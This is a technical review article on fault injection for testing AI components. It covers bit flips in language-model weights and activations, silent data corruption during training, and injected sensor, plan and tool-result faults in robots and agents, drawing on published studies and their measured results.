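# Fault injection for assessing AI components: what it reveals, what it cannot cover, and why it verifies better than it estimates risk

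## What is fault injection?

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a running system, a prototype or an executable model and observe the effects. They might flip a bit in memory, hold a sensor at one value or delay a message between two computers. Ordinary tests supply inputs and check outputs, but fault injection also supplies faults, which makes it well suited to checking safeguards such as backup sensors and error-detecting circuits that are needed only when something breaks. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe faults as the specific inputs of such mechanisms. In normal operation these faults may occur years apart, and injection makes them occur sooner.

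Engineers developed fault injection for computer hardware and now also apply it to AI components, whose behaviour comes more from training data than from rules a programmer wrote. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected 160 papers and code repositories on the subject. They divide an AI system into six layers, from the service people use, through the model and its software framework, down to the computing infrastructure, and find failures at every layer. Much of the interest in fault injection comes from safety engineering. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and rated fifteen groups of methods by how well they cope with modern production systems. Only fault injection got their top rating for AI components, which they argue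 are often black boxes and difficult to analyse mathematically.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, words that everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event, visible from outside the system, in which the service it delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the defect or disturbance that is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

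The words "adjudged or hypothesized" are there because an investigator working backwards from an accident has to decide where to stop. This difficulty mostly disappears in an injection experiment because the engineers know which fault they introduced.

For example, *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection* (Moradi, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) tests an adaptive cruise controller in a simulated car. The controller holds the speed the driver has chosen but slows the car when the vehicle in front is closer than a set safe distance. It combines data from a radar, a camera and a velocity sensor. The injected fault is a stuck velocity sensor. Its signal is correct until time t_f and then stays at a fixed value v_f, regardless of the car's actual speed.

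Suppose v_f is lower than the car's true speed. The controller now stores the wrong speed, which is an error. It then calculates that the car is too slow, so its acceleration value is also wrong, which is a second error caused by the first. The car speeds up and closes on the vehicle ahead. When the gap drops below the safe distance, the car has failed in the technical sense, even if it hits nothing. In the simulation by Moradi and colleagues without a fault, the gap stayed above the safe distance throughout. In the faulty run they plotted, the gap was too small between 12 and 20 seconds.

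Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on which system is being considered. The stuck reading is a failure to the sensor's maker but an external fault to the controller's designer. Avižienis and colleagues describe how a component's failure acts as a fault on any component that receives its service, so the chain continues up through the system. Anyone who reads a failure percentage therefore needs to know where the researchers drew the system's boundary. If a bit flip makes a neural network mislabel an image, the network has failed, but for the robot that uses the network, the wrong label is only an error until the robot does something wrong.

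A fault does not always cause a failure. It may lie dormant because the computation never reaches it. Even if it produces an error, Avižienis and colleagues list several reasons why the error may not cause a failure: the program may overwrite the wrong value, the service may never need that part of the state, or redundancy may mask the error. Some of this redundancy is accidental, and they consider it hard, if not impossible, to build a system without any redundancy.

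### The parts of a campaign

A single injection reveals little, so engineers plan campaigns, which are sets of runs with a stated fault model, workload and pass criterion. Arlat and colleagues describe a campaign by four sets whose initials spell FARM. F is the set of faults to inject. A is the set of activations, the data that exercise the target system and, through it, the injected faults. R is the set of readouts collected during the runs, and M is the set of measures that engineers calculate from F, A and R. Each run combines one fault with one activation and produces its own readouts.

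Activations matter as much as faults because the two together determine which errors arise. A corrupted instruction has no effect if the workload never executes it, and a speed sensor stuck at 100 km/h does no harm while the car is travelling at 100 km/h.

For the cruise controller, the parts of a campaign look like this:

| Part | In the cruise-control experiment | FARM set |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The simulated car with its controller and sensors | |
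| Fault model | Velocity signal stuck at one value from a chosen moment | F |
| Workload | A drive in which another vehicle cuts into the lane and later leaves it | A |
| Injector | Software that replaces the velocity signal with the stuck value | |
| Fault-free run | The same drive with a working sensor | |
| Observations | Acceleration and distance to the vehicle ahead | R |
| Pass criterion | The distance never falls below the safe distance | |
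| Result | For example, the number of faults that break the safe distance | M |

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) lists the other equipment a laboratory needs around this core: a library of faults, a workload generator, a monitor to track execution, programs to collect and analyse the data, and a controller to run the experiment. It also compares the stages at which engineers can inject faults. During design, they inject faults into a simulation, which is cheap, but the results depend on the model's simplifying assumptions. Injecting faults into a prototype avoids assumptions about the design and gives more accurate results, but the prototype has to be built first.

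Engineers compare each faulty run with a fault-free run, also called a golden run, to determine whether an odd output came from the injected fault. This comparison isolates the effect of the fault but doesn't show whether the fault-free output was correct. That limitation matters more for AI than for a circuit, because a neural network can be wrong with no fault present, and a faulty run that reproduces the same wrong answer will count as unaffected.

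The pass criterion can be stricter or looser than "same output as before". Arlat and colleagues write such criteria as logical statements that are true or false of a run. Their example of a fail-safe property is

*p = (fault not activated) or (error signalled)*

A run passes if the fault never became active or if the system raised an alarm, even if the system stopped working. It fails if the fault became active and the system raised no alarm. Every run has to end at some time T, and if the expected alarm has not come by then, the engineers cannot tell whether it would have come later or never.

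### What can happen in a run

Most of the outcomes researchers count fall into four types. A masked fault has no effect on the output they are watching. Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no crash or warning. In a crash or hang, the system stops or no longer responds. A safety violation is behaviour that breaks a stated safety requirement, such as a minimum distance between two cars.

The middle two correspond to categories in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, who distinguish failures of content from halts, and signalled failures from unsignalled ones. Silent corruption is an unsignalled failure of content. It is often more troublesome than a crash, because a stopped component is comparatively easy to notice and replace, while a plausible wrong number passes straight to the next component. Some designers aim for systems that can fail only by halting.

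A safety violation concerns the whole car or robot, while the other outcomes usually concern the output of one component. A run with silent corruption in the controller can therefore also count as a safety violation on the road, or involve no violation if the value was only slightly wrong or the road was empty.

"Masked" means that no effect appeared in the chosen output during the chosen time. The graph that Arlat and colleagues use to classify runs has separate paths for faults that never became active, errors that the system detected and tolerated, and errors that it apparently tolerated without detecting them. They found the undetected cases hard to diagnose because the error might still be in the system, or some mechanism that nobody was observing might have removed it.

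These distinctions change the detection rate. If engineers inject 1,000 faults, 400 become active, and the safeguard detects 380 of those, the rate is 38% of injected faults or 95% of active ones. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the safeguard.

### Type, location and time

Moradi and colleagues describe a fault by its type, location and time. The type is what goes wrong, such as a stuck value, added noise or a delay, along with any parameters, like the value at which a sensor sticks. The location is the signal, memory cell or component that the fault affects. The time is when the fault begins and, if it is transient, how long it lasts. The fault space is the set of all combinations that a fault model allows. In the cruise-control experiment, the researchers fixed the type and location and searched over the stuck value and starting time.

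Older experiments on ordinary computers had already found that such choices matter. Hsueh and colleagues describe tests on Sun workstations, using a tool called Ferrari, in which error detection depended heavily on the type of fault. Location also mattered, with the system detecting faults in a task's own memory most often and missing many in input/output routines and system libraries, because the programs ran those parts less often. A software injector can insert a fault when a timer runs out or when a particular event occurs, such as access to a specific memory address. The timer is simpler, but its effects are less predictable because it goes off regardless of what the program is doing.

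### Origins in hardware testing

Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effects. Messaline, a later and more refined tool from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, forced wrong signals onto chip pins through probes and sockets. Arlat's group set out a general procedure for physical injection on prototypes in *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990). Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation, and compared it with the other to detect flipped bits. A group in Vienna compared radiation, electromagnetic interference and pin-level injection on one fault-tolerant computer, and found that they produced different kinds of error and exercised different safeguards. By the time Hsueh and colleagues surveyed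 the field in 1997, interest had grown in tools that used only software to corrupt memory and registers. These tools needed no expensive hardware and could target applications and operating systems, but they could inject faults only into locations that software can access. Most fault injection into neural networks descends from this software approach.

### Similar kinds of testing

Several other methods also put a system under unusual stress. Adversarial-example testing leaves the system intact and searches for crafted inputs, such as slightly altered images, that make a model go wrong. Fuzzing sends large numbers of invalid or unexpected inputs to a program's interfaces, mainly to find bugs and security holes. Mutation testing evaluates a program's existing tests by making small changes to its code and checking whether the tests catch them. Chaos engineering is fault injection on distributed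 services, often live ones, where engineers shut down machines or slow the network to see whether the service keeps running.

Definitions of fault injection vary. Yu and colleagues count mutation testing as a form of software fault injection, and include simulated external attacks among the faults that testers can inject into an AI service. The fault model matters more than the label. Radiation flips bits regardless of the consequences, whereas an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage, so a failure percentage from one case does not apply to the other.

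### Coverage and claims

Morozov and colleagues qualify their high rating with two reservations. Fault injection cannot guarantee comprehensive coverage of failure scenarios, and engineers usually use it for verification (checking whether a system meets a stated requirement) rather than risk assessment. Older papers describe similar limits on what it can measure. Hsueh and colleagues write that injection does not provide measures such as the mean time between failures. Arlat and colleagues point out that its estimates are conditional, because they give the probability that a safeguard works once a fault has occurred but not how often faults occur.

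The value of a campaign for an AI component therefore depends on how much of the fault space its results can cover, given that the engineers will have tried only a small part of it. It also depends on whether the results support only the claim that a safeguard handles the faults in the fault model, or also claims about how likely and how severe harm from the whole system would be.

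## How are faults put into a neural network, and what do they do?

A running neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and an injector can corrupt its weights or its activations. Weights are set during training and stay in memory from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes for every input and passes on. Researchers flip bits in a weight to imitate a memory fault, and in an activation to imitate a fault in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

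Most recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the ones before it. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

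### Corrupting a weight

A weight injection happens before inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, carried out more than 13 million injections on LLMs, and their procedure for weights is typical:

1. Run the model without a fault and record its score. The model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.
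2. Draw a location at random: a block, a layer within it, and a row and column in that layer's table of weights.
3. Flip two randomly chosen bits of the weight stored there.
4. Run the model on the prompt and score the output.
5. Flip the same two bits again, which restores the weight for the next run.

Some researchers flip two bits in a weight because the memory of modern GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, usually has error-correcting codes, which are extra stored bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit but not two. Other researchers flip only one because, they argue, some GPUs lack full protection and one bit is the smallest possible disturbance. Either way, the model uses the wrong weight for every token of its answer.

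### Corrupting an activation

An activation exists only for a moment, so the injector has to act while the model is running. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes an injector, LLMFI, that does this with hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the software framework in which most LLMs run, calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. At the scheduled moment, the hook takes the layer's output, flips one bit in one of its numbers and returns the altered output, which the rest of the network uses. The hook doesn't change the weights, and the layer computes correctly the next time.

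The error can still have lasting effects. If it changes the token the model picks, every later token builds on the wrong one. It can also enter the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens that the model reuses when computing each new one. The effect therefore depends on when the fault occurs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini was right 84.00% of the time without faults. Huang and colleagues measured 79.35% when the activation fault occurred during the first output token. Later faults left accuracy at 84.00%, because the first token was already the answer.

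Long answers are more exposed to weight faults because a weight fault disturbs every pass through the network, while an activation fault disturbs only one. On HumanEval, a programming test, an activation fault during prompt processing lowered the average accuracy of three models from 42.43% to 40.18%. A weight fault at the same stage lowered it to 38.23%.

### Tools, then and now

Earlier injectors were designed for image classifiers and similar networks. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes one for TensorFlow, then the most popular machine-learning framework. TensorFlow did not let programmers alter a network's graph of operations after building it, so TensorFI made a copy of the graph whose operations could produce wrong outputs on request. The user changed one line of code and wrote a configuration file giving the fault type, the operations to target and the probability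 of a fault in each. TensorFI could set an output to zero, replace values with random ones or flip bits. It then compared each run with the fault-free run and logged the results. It did not cover training or faults in the weights.

In 2018, Reagen and colleagues published Ares, a framework for measuring the resilience of deep neural networks. PyTorchFI automated the injection of activation faults in PyTorch through hooks. Sun and Coalson's group still use hooks much like PyTorchFI's. LLMFI also lets users choose the stage of text generation at which a fault occurs, and it slows inference by only 10 to 15%.

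The other current approach works one level down, on the instructions that the GPU executes. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, extended a tool called NVBitFI, which flips bits in the GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the operands of each instruction. Some of these instructions calculate memory addresses, and a flipped bit in an address can crash the program or send a correct result to the wrong place. Hooks miss these faults because they change only the numbers in a layer's output. How closely any of these software flips resembles a real hardware fault is a separate question.

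### One bit in a 32-bit number

Whether a flip matters depends first on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit (bit 31), eight exponent bits (30 to 23) and 23 mantissa bits (22 to 0). If S is the sign bit, and E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers, then

*value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23)*

for any E from 1 to 254. The remaining two exponent codes are special. E = 255 means infinity if M is zero and "not a number" (NaN) otherwise. E = 0 is for zero and for extremely small numbers, whose value is 2^(−126) × M / 2^23.

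0.5 is 2^(−1), so its exponent field E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit, adds 128 and makes E 254, so the value becomes 2^127. For 1.0, E is 127, and the same flip makes it 255, which turns the value into infinity. 3.0 is 1.5 × 2, so E is 128, or 10000000. Bit 30 is already 1, so flipping it makes E 0 and the value very close to zero.

| Original value | Bit flipped | New value |
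|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 (top exponent bit) | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 1.0 | 30 | infinity |
| 3.0 | 30 | about 5.9 × 10^−39 |
| 0.5 | 31 (sign) | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 22 (top mantissa bit) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | about 0.50000006 |

Bit 30 is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and most weights in a typical network are that small. A random flip in such a number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting bit 30 and making the number enormous. Most of the other 31 flips change the value slightly or shrink it.

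Chai and colleagues observed this in a running LLM. A flip of bit 30 changed a register's value from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37, and the instructions that followed spread the error until the output was wrong. They also injected 500 faults at each bit position they tested. Flips of bit 30 silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4% of runs for GPT2 models and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Crashes depended much less on which bit was flipped. That makes sense for memory addresses, which are whole numbers that a flip of almost any bit can make invalid.

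A fault's effect also depends on the surrounding computation. Each number in a layer's output is a sum of weights multiplied by activations. An error of 6 × 10^−8 in one weight disappears in the sum, while a weight of 10^38 swamps every other term unless the activation it multiplies is zero. Even a noticeable error at the end of the network may do no harm, since the text changes only if a different token gets the highest score.

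### What limits the damage

One defence is to clip activations to the range they occupy in fault-free operation. If that range ends at 10, a value of 1.7 × 10^38 becomes 10, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms the other values. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues) takes the limits from the values that occur while the model generates its first token, and applies them only in the layers it identifies as critical. This reduced silent corruption by 93% on average and made the models about 3% slower. However, clipping cannot catch an error that stays within the normal range, such as 0.5 turning into −0.5 or 3.0 turning into nearly 0.

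Normalisation layers, which transformers already contain, have a partly similar effect. They rescale the list of activations for each token, often by dividing by its root mean square. If one value out of n is enormous (though not so large that its square overflows), this division reduces it to roughly √n and all the others to near zero. Phi-3.5-mini has 3,072 values per token, so the faulty value is capped at about 55. The token still loses most of its other information, so normalisation helps most against moderate errors.

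The size of the worst error depends on the number format. LLMs usually run in 16-bit formats such as float16, which has five exponent bits, or bfloat16, which has eight. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in float16 but 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16, as it does in the 32-bit format. In an 8-bit integer format, no single flip can move a value by more than half the available range. Huang and colleagues found that integers recovered best, followed by float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16, as expected from these differences. Bfloat16 comes last because exponent bits make up half of each number, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format.

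Number formats that withstand faults better can reduce accuracy when no fault occurs. When Huang's group converted one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini to 8-bit integers, accuracy under faults on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. Given those figures, faults would have to affect about 39% of all answers before the change improved average accuracy, and real hardware is far more reliable than that. Such a change can therefore be justified only by preventing the worst errors, which average accuracy does not measure.

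### Results for language models

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) report the newest results on corrupted weights in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of models with around 30 billion weights. Their accuracy figures in the table are for Qwen3.6-27B turning requests into smart-home commands.

| Study | Models | Injected fault | Number of injections | Result |
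|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Coalson and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3, at 7 to 8 billion weights | One or two flips in an activation, or two in a weight | Over 13 million | Task scores fell by 2.28% on average and 13.09% at most |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 7B | One flip in an activation or a weight | 10 per question and setting | Accuracy, averaged over the models, fell by up to about 4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on maths and code |
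| Chai and colleagues | GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, in two sizes each | One to eight flips in GPU registers | 4,000 runs per model | 21.7% of runs went wrong with one flip, 85.6% with eight |
| Rubey and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Two flips in a weight | Over 4,300 runs across all their models and tasks | Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4% |

The percentages are not comparable because the two groups measured different things. Chai's group counted a run as wrong if the program crashed or if any token differed from the fault-free text, even when the answer was still right. Sun and Coalson's group measured how far task scores fell, so a reworded but correct answer did not lower the score on their multiple-choice and maths tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, scores went up under activation faults.

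The harm is also spread unevenly, which can't be seen from an average. In the smart-home test, faults raised mean output length by 51.3%. Rubey and colleagues traced 96% of the extra tokens across their three benchmarks to runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. A drop of a few points in accuracy can therefore come from a few runs that fail completely, while many others show no visible change.

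The studies agree most closely on which bits are most harmful to flip. When Huang and colleagues flipped bit 14, the top exponent bit in float16, in Phi-3.5-mini's activations, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.79%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. Chai's group used a different tool and different models and also found silent errors concentrated at the top of the exponent.

Studies also broadly agree that the end of the network is fragile. Errors there have few later layers to dampen them. Huang's group found that accuracy held steady when activation faults were in the early and middle blocks but declined when they were in the last three or four. Chai and colleagues found the highest vulnerability in the output layer, which converts the final activations into a score for each possible token. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's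 output went on to corrupt the answer, compared with roughly 3 to 6% for attention and MLP parts and generally below 2% for normalisation layers.

In Huang's experiments, the most vulnerable part of the last block was the down-projection, the MLP layer that compresses a long list of activations back to the model's normal width. Faults there reduced DeepSeek's accuracy on BoolQ from 82.13% to 72.13%. The layer that expands the list was the most robust. Huang's group attribute this to dimension, arguing that expansion spreads an error over many numbers while compression concentrates it. Position could explain the difference equally well, since the down-projection's output goes straight into the running total that each block passes on, while an error in the expanding layer must first pass through the rest of the MLP.

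Studies disagree about how vulnerable early layers are. In Chai's tests, the first block of the larger Llama 3.2 model had an error rate close to 30%, far above its later blocks, but Huang's group found early blocks safe. Their methods differ enough to explain this. Huang's layer-by-layer tests placed faults only in the computation of the first output token and checked whether the final answer was right. Chai's tests allowed faults in any instruction, including address calculations, and counted any changed token as an error.

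The two largest hook-based studies also reached different conclusions about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Huang and colleagues found them more robust than ordinary models against weight faults, because many faults affect parts that are not in use. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found them more vulnerable on multiple-choice tasks, where a fault can change which parts the model selects, but more reliable when generating text. Each group compared only one such model with an ordinary one, so the conflicting results may be due to the particular models tested.

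### Faults during training

A brief fault during training can permanently change the weights, whereas in an inference experiment researchers can undo the fault by restoring the weight. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the software computes the loss (a measure of how wrong they are), and a backward pass, which calculates a gradient for every weight. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. A fault in either pass can alter this adjustment. Later steps start from the altered weights but may repair the damage, so researchers have to follow a whole training run and compare it with a fault-free run that uses the same data in the same order.

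Silent data corruption occurs in large-scale training. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into the matrix multiplications of small Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only faults in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while those in the backward pass did much more harm because they went directly into the gradients. The harm also depended on how often faults occurred. With faults in one sensitive routine at every step, the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38, compared with 4.30 without faults. With a fault at one step in a hundred, it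 was 4.33, and at one in a thousand there was no measurable difference.

Training software usually guards against huge gradients by clipping them. If their overall size, ‖G‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies them all by τ/‖G‖. Clipping prevented most of the severe damage. But a fault can make ‖G‖ infinite, and then the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from that step's data. When thousands of GPUs pool their gradients, one faulty chip could in principle waste a step for all of them, although Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU and did not test this.

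In longer runs, the researchers chose the routines and bits that did the most damage without crashing the training, and injected a fault about every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind fault-free ones. Watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeating any suspicious step brought the loss back to its fault-free level and added about 1% to computing time. The fault rates were far higher than in real data centres, so the lost steps show how training reacts to faults but don't predict how many a company would lose.

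Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, got a different result for the forward pass. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, at 1% of training steps, in two models with about 130 million weights. Faults in the MLP caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the attention part draws on, hardly moved the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Someone watching the loss curve could easily miss these faults. Altenbernd's group may have found the forward pass so robust because their injections corrupted far fewer numbers.

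Both groups found the backward pass broadly sensitive, and the floating-point format helps explain why. Gradients are often tiny, and a gradient of 0.0001 has the exponent code 01110001, in which four of the eight bits are 0, compared with two for 0.5. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, so small gradients have more bits that can do harm. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a power of two during training, which shifts the gradients to exponent codes with more 1s. A flip is then more likely to turn a 1 into a 0, which shrinks the gradient instead of enlarging it.

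All these experiments concern temporary faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent faults, which come from manufacturing defects or wear and may show up only under certain operating conditions. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied faulty hardware without injecting faults. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests by computing wrong results, and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines.

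The errors were mostly small, and the error in the gradients was at most 5.1% of their true size. In training from scratch, the loss curves on the faulty machines looked identical to those on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy run. When Ma and colleagues further trained an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy ones. But on one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task. The resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 90.79%. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other tasks.

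## How do robots and software agents fail under injected faults?

In most applications, a neural network is one module among many. In a robot, it takes data from sensors and sends commands to motors. In a software agent, a language model calls tools such as a search engine and uses what they return. The surrounding modules can absorb a fault or amplify it. A gripper that opens wide can still grasp a block that is slightly out of place, but a false search result can end up in a calculation and then in a report that someone acts on.

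Rubey and colleagues corrupted the model's weights but left the agent's tools and other software intact. Most system-level experiments instead corrupt the data passed between the model and the other modules, and leave the model itself intact.

### Injection between modules

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a fault injector that runs as an extra node between a sensor and the nodes that use its data. The injector receives each message from the camera or the lidar (a laser scanner) and, at a chosen frequency, replaces the data with wrong values, delays the message or drops it.

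Simple changes to a message can imitate different physical causes. In *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), a paper on the software of an autonomous racing car, a constant offset represents sensor drift, a multiplier represents a unit-conversion mistake, and a repeated value represents a stuck signal. The cruise-control experiments by Moradi and colleagues used stuck-signal faults. DriveFI, a fault injector for self-driving software, also works on whole driving systems.

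The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) injects faults into frames from sensors that observe a car's surroundings. It injects them in bursts of consecutive frames and leaves some frames at the start and end clean for comparison. Most of the faults come in four severity levels, and each frame receives at most one fault.

Altered messages don't reproduce every hardware problem. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) criticises methods that only add noise to a robot's control signals, and changes the simulated robot instead. For example, it imitates a worn joint by reducing the joint's damping, so the arm moves more loosely.

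Different faults can also cause the same visible failure. *SUNSET* (2026) injects 11 faults into a ROS-based system that labels the contents of camera images, and the faults produce only five kinds of failure. A disconnected camera and a faulty camera driver both stop the images, but they need different repairs.

### Four faults in one robot arm

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) injected faults at four points in a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it in a target zone. The language model Llama 3 wrote the plan in a structured text format, and a program checked the format before the arm moved.

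| Fault | Successful runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | The arm placed the block |
| Outdated sensor reading | 15 of 15 | The gripper tolerated the position error |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | The arm lost the block whenever the grip slipped |
| Target shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | The block ended up outside the target zone |
| Corrupted plan | 0 of 15 | The format check rejected the plan and the arm never moved |

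The outdated reading put the block 2.5 cm too high, but the error didn't matter because the gripper had an 8 cm opening. The test was weaker than Joy had planned because the settings called for delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history. All three severity levels therefore injected the same fault.

The last two faults have the same success rate, but a corrupted plan left the arm standing still, while an unreachable target was the only fault that triggered the safety monitor. An engineer who looked only at completed tasks would miss this difference.

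Joy also ran every test with a scripted planner in place of Llama 3. Under the three physical faults, both planners succeeded and failed in exactly the same runs, so using the scripted planner instead of the language model would not have prevented those failures. The scripted planner succeeded in all 15 runs of the corrupted-plan test, but only because it produced no text for the injector to corrupt. The experiment covered one task with five runs per setting, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a source of failure rates.

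The system's failure behaviour is heterogeneous. It stops safely under one fault, drops its load under another and carries on normally under a third. It has no single failure rate because the rate depends on which faults the engineers inject, and the kind of failure also changes with the fault class.

### EAST: from unsafe behaviour to injected fault

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two-armed robots on a much larger scale. It used digital twins, which are detailed simulations of physical systems, so no real robot was at risk.

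They started from the harm and worked back to faults that could cause it. They collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers and kept the 81 that described a safety consequence or a safety condition they could check. They sorted these into six observable types of unsafe behaviour: unsafe contact, loss of grip, bad release or placement, confusion about the target, mistimed action, and unsafe starting conditions or recovery. A seventh class, for hazardous contexts such as a harmful instruction, can overlap with any of the six.

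The researchers then linked each class to one or more operators, which are routines that each inject one kind of fault. Six of the eight operators can test for loss of grip, and one operator, which moves or turns an object before the robot starts, can test for five of the six observable types.

Three fault operators have timing settings. The first delays commands to an arm by a set number of calls to the policy (the network that controls the robot). Each call produces a sequence of upcoming movements, so the delay in seconds depends on how often the system calls the policy. The second overrides a gripper command within a window tied to an event in the task. The third changes when one arm releases an object relative to when the other arm is ready to take it. A fault timed by events hits the critical moment even if the robot gets there earlier or later than usual.

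Tian and colleagues tested two policies, ACT and RDT, on six tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other, hammering, and opening a microwave. Both policies use camera images and joint positions, but only RDT takes written instructions. The experiment had 74 combinations of task, policy and fault operator, excluding impossible ones such as an instruction fault in ACT.

A run counts as a safety failure only if the records confirm that the fault took effect, that the policy met the intended hazard, and that the robot then broke a safety rule. The second condition excludes runs that end too early, for example before the handover that the fault was meant to disturb. In the first experiment, 699 of 1,600 injected runs (43.7%) were safety failures.

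| Injected fault | Safety failures, of 200 runs | Task failures without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Target hidden in the camera image | 85 | 50 |
| Target removed from the instruction | 67 | 34 |
| Roles swapped in the instruction | 67 | 34 |
| Object moved or turned | 68 | 84 |
| Friction changed | 68 | 34 |
| Gripper command overridden | 76 | 97 |
| One arm's commands delayed | 68 | 37 |
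| Handover release mistimed | 200 | 0 |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the operator in the last row, and falls to 35.6% without it. That operator makes one arm let go before the other is ready, which is almost a violation in itself, so its 100% failure rate isn't surprising.

Five very different faults each caused 67 or 68 safety failures. The faults may be equally dangerous, or many of the violations may have had more to do with the task and the policy than with the fault. Fault-free runs would normally settle this, but the 600 in a later experiment contained no injected hazard for the policy to meet. None counted as a safety failure, and under the definition they hardly could have. The faults differed more clearly in how often they caused ordinary task failures, from none of the runs to almost half.

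In that later experiment, EAST produced 515 valid tests, of which 182 ended in a safety failure. In 82 of those 182, the robot still completed its task. In one case, the researchers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot at first released the container too far from its proper place, which broke a safety rule, but later put it on the plate and passed the task check. A benchmark that checks only the final state would record a success. Choosing at random among valid tests revealed safety failures at about the same rate (36.1%, compared with 35.3% for EAST), but reached only 59 to 63 of the 74 combinations, while EAST reached all 74 every time.

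All of this happened in simulation, where contact forces, sensor behaviour and controller timing can differ from those of a physical robot.

### False and missing tool results

Software agents have a similar boundary where they call their tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an injector that sits between agent and tool, like the extra node in ROS. It can change a few characters or words in a result, return the wrong type of data, report an error, delay the answer or withhold it.

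To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that offer MCP tools. Explicit error messages made up 71.2% of the mix, and 91.3% of the faults were permanent, recurring on every call until someone fixed them. People are more likely to report lasting faults than passing ones, so the researchers describe the mix as a stress test.

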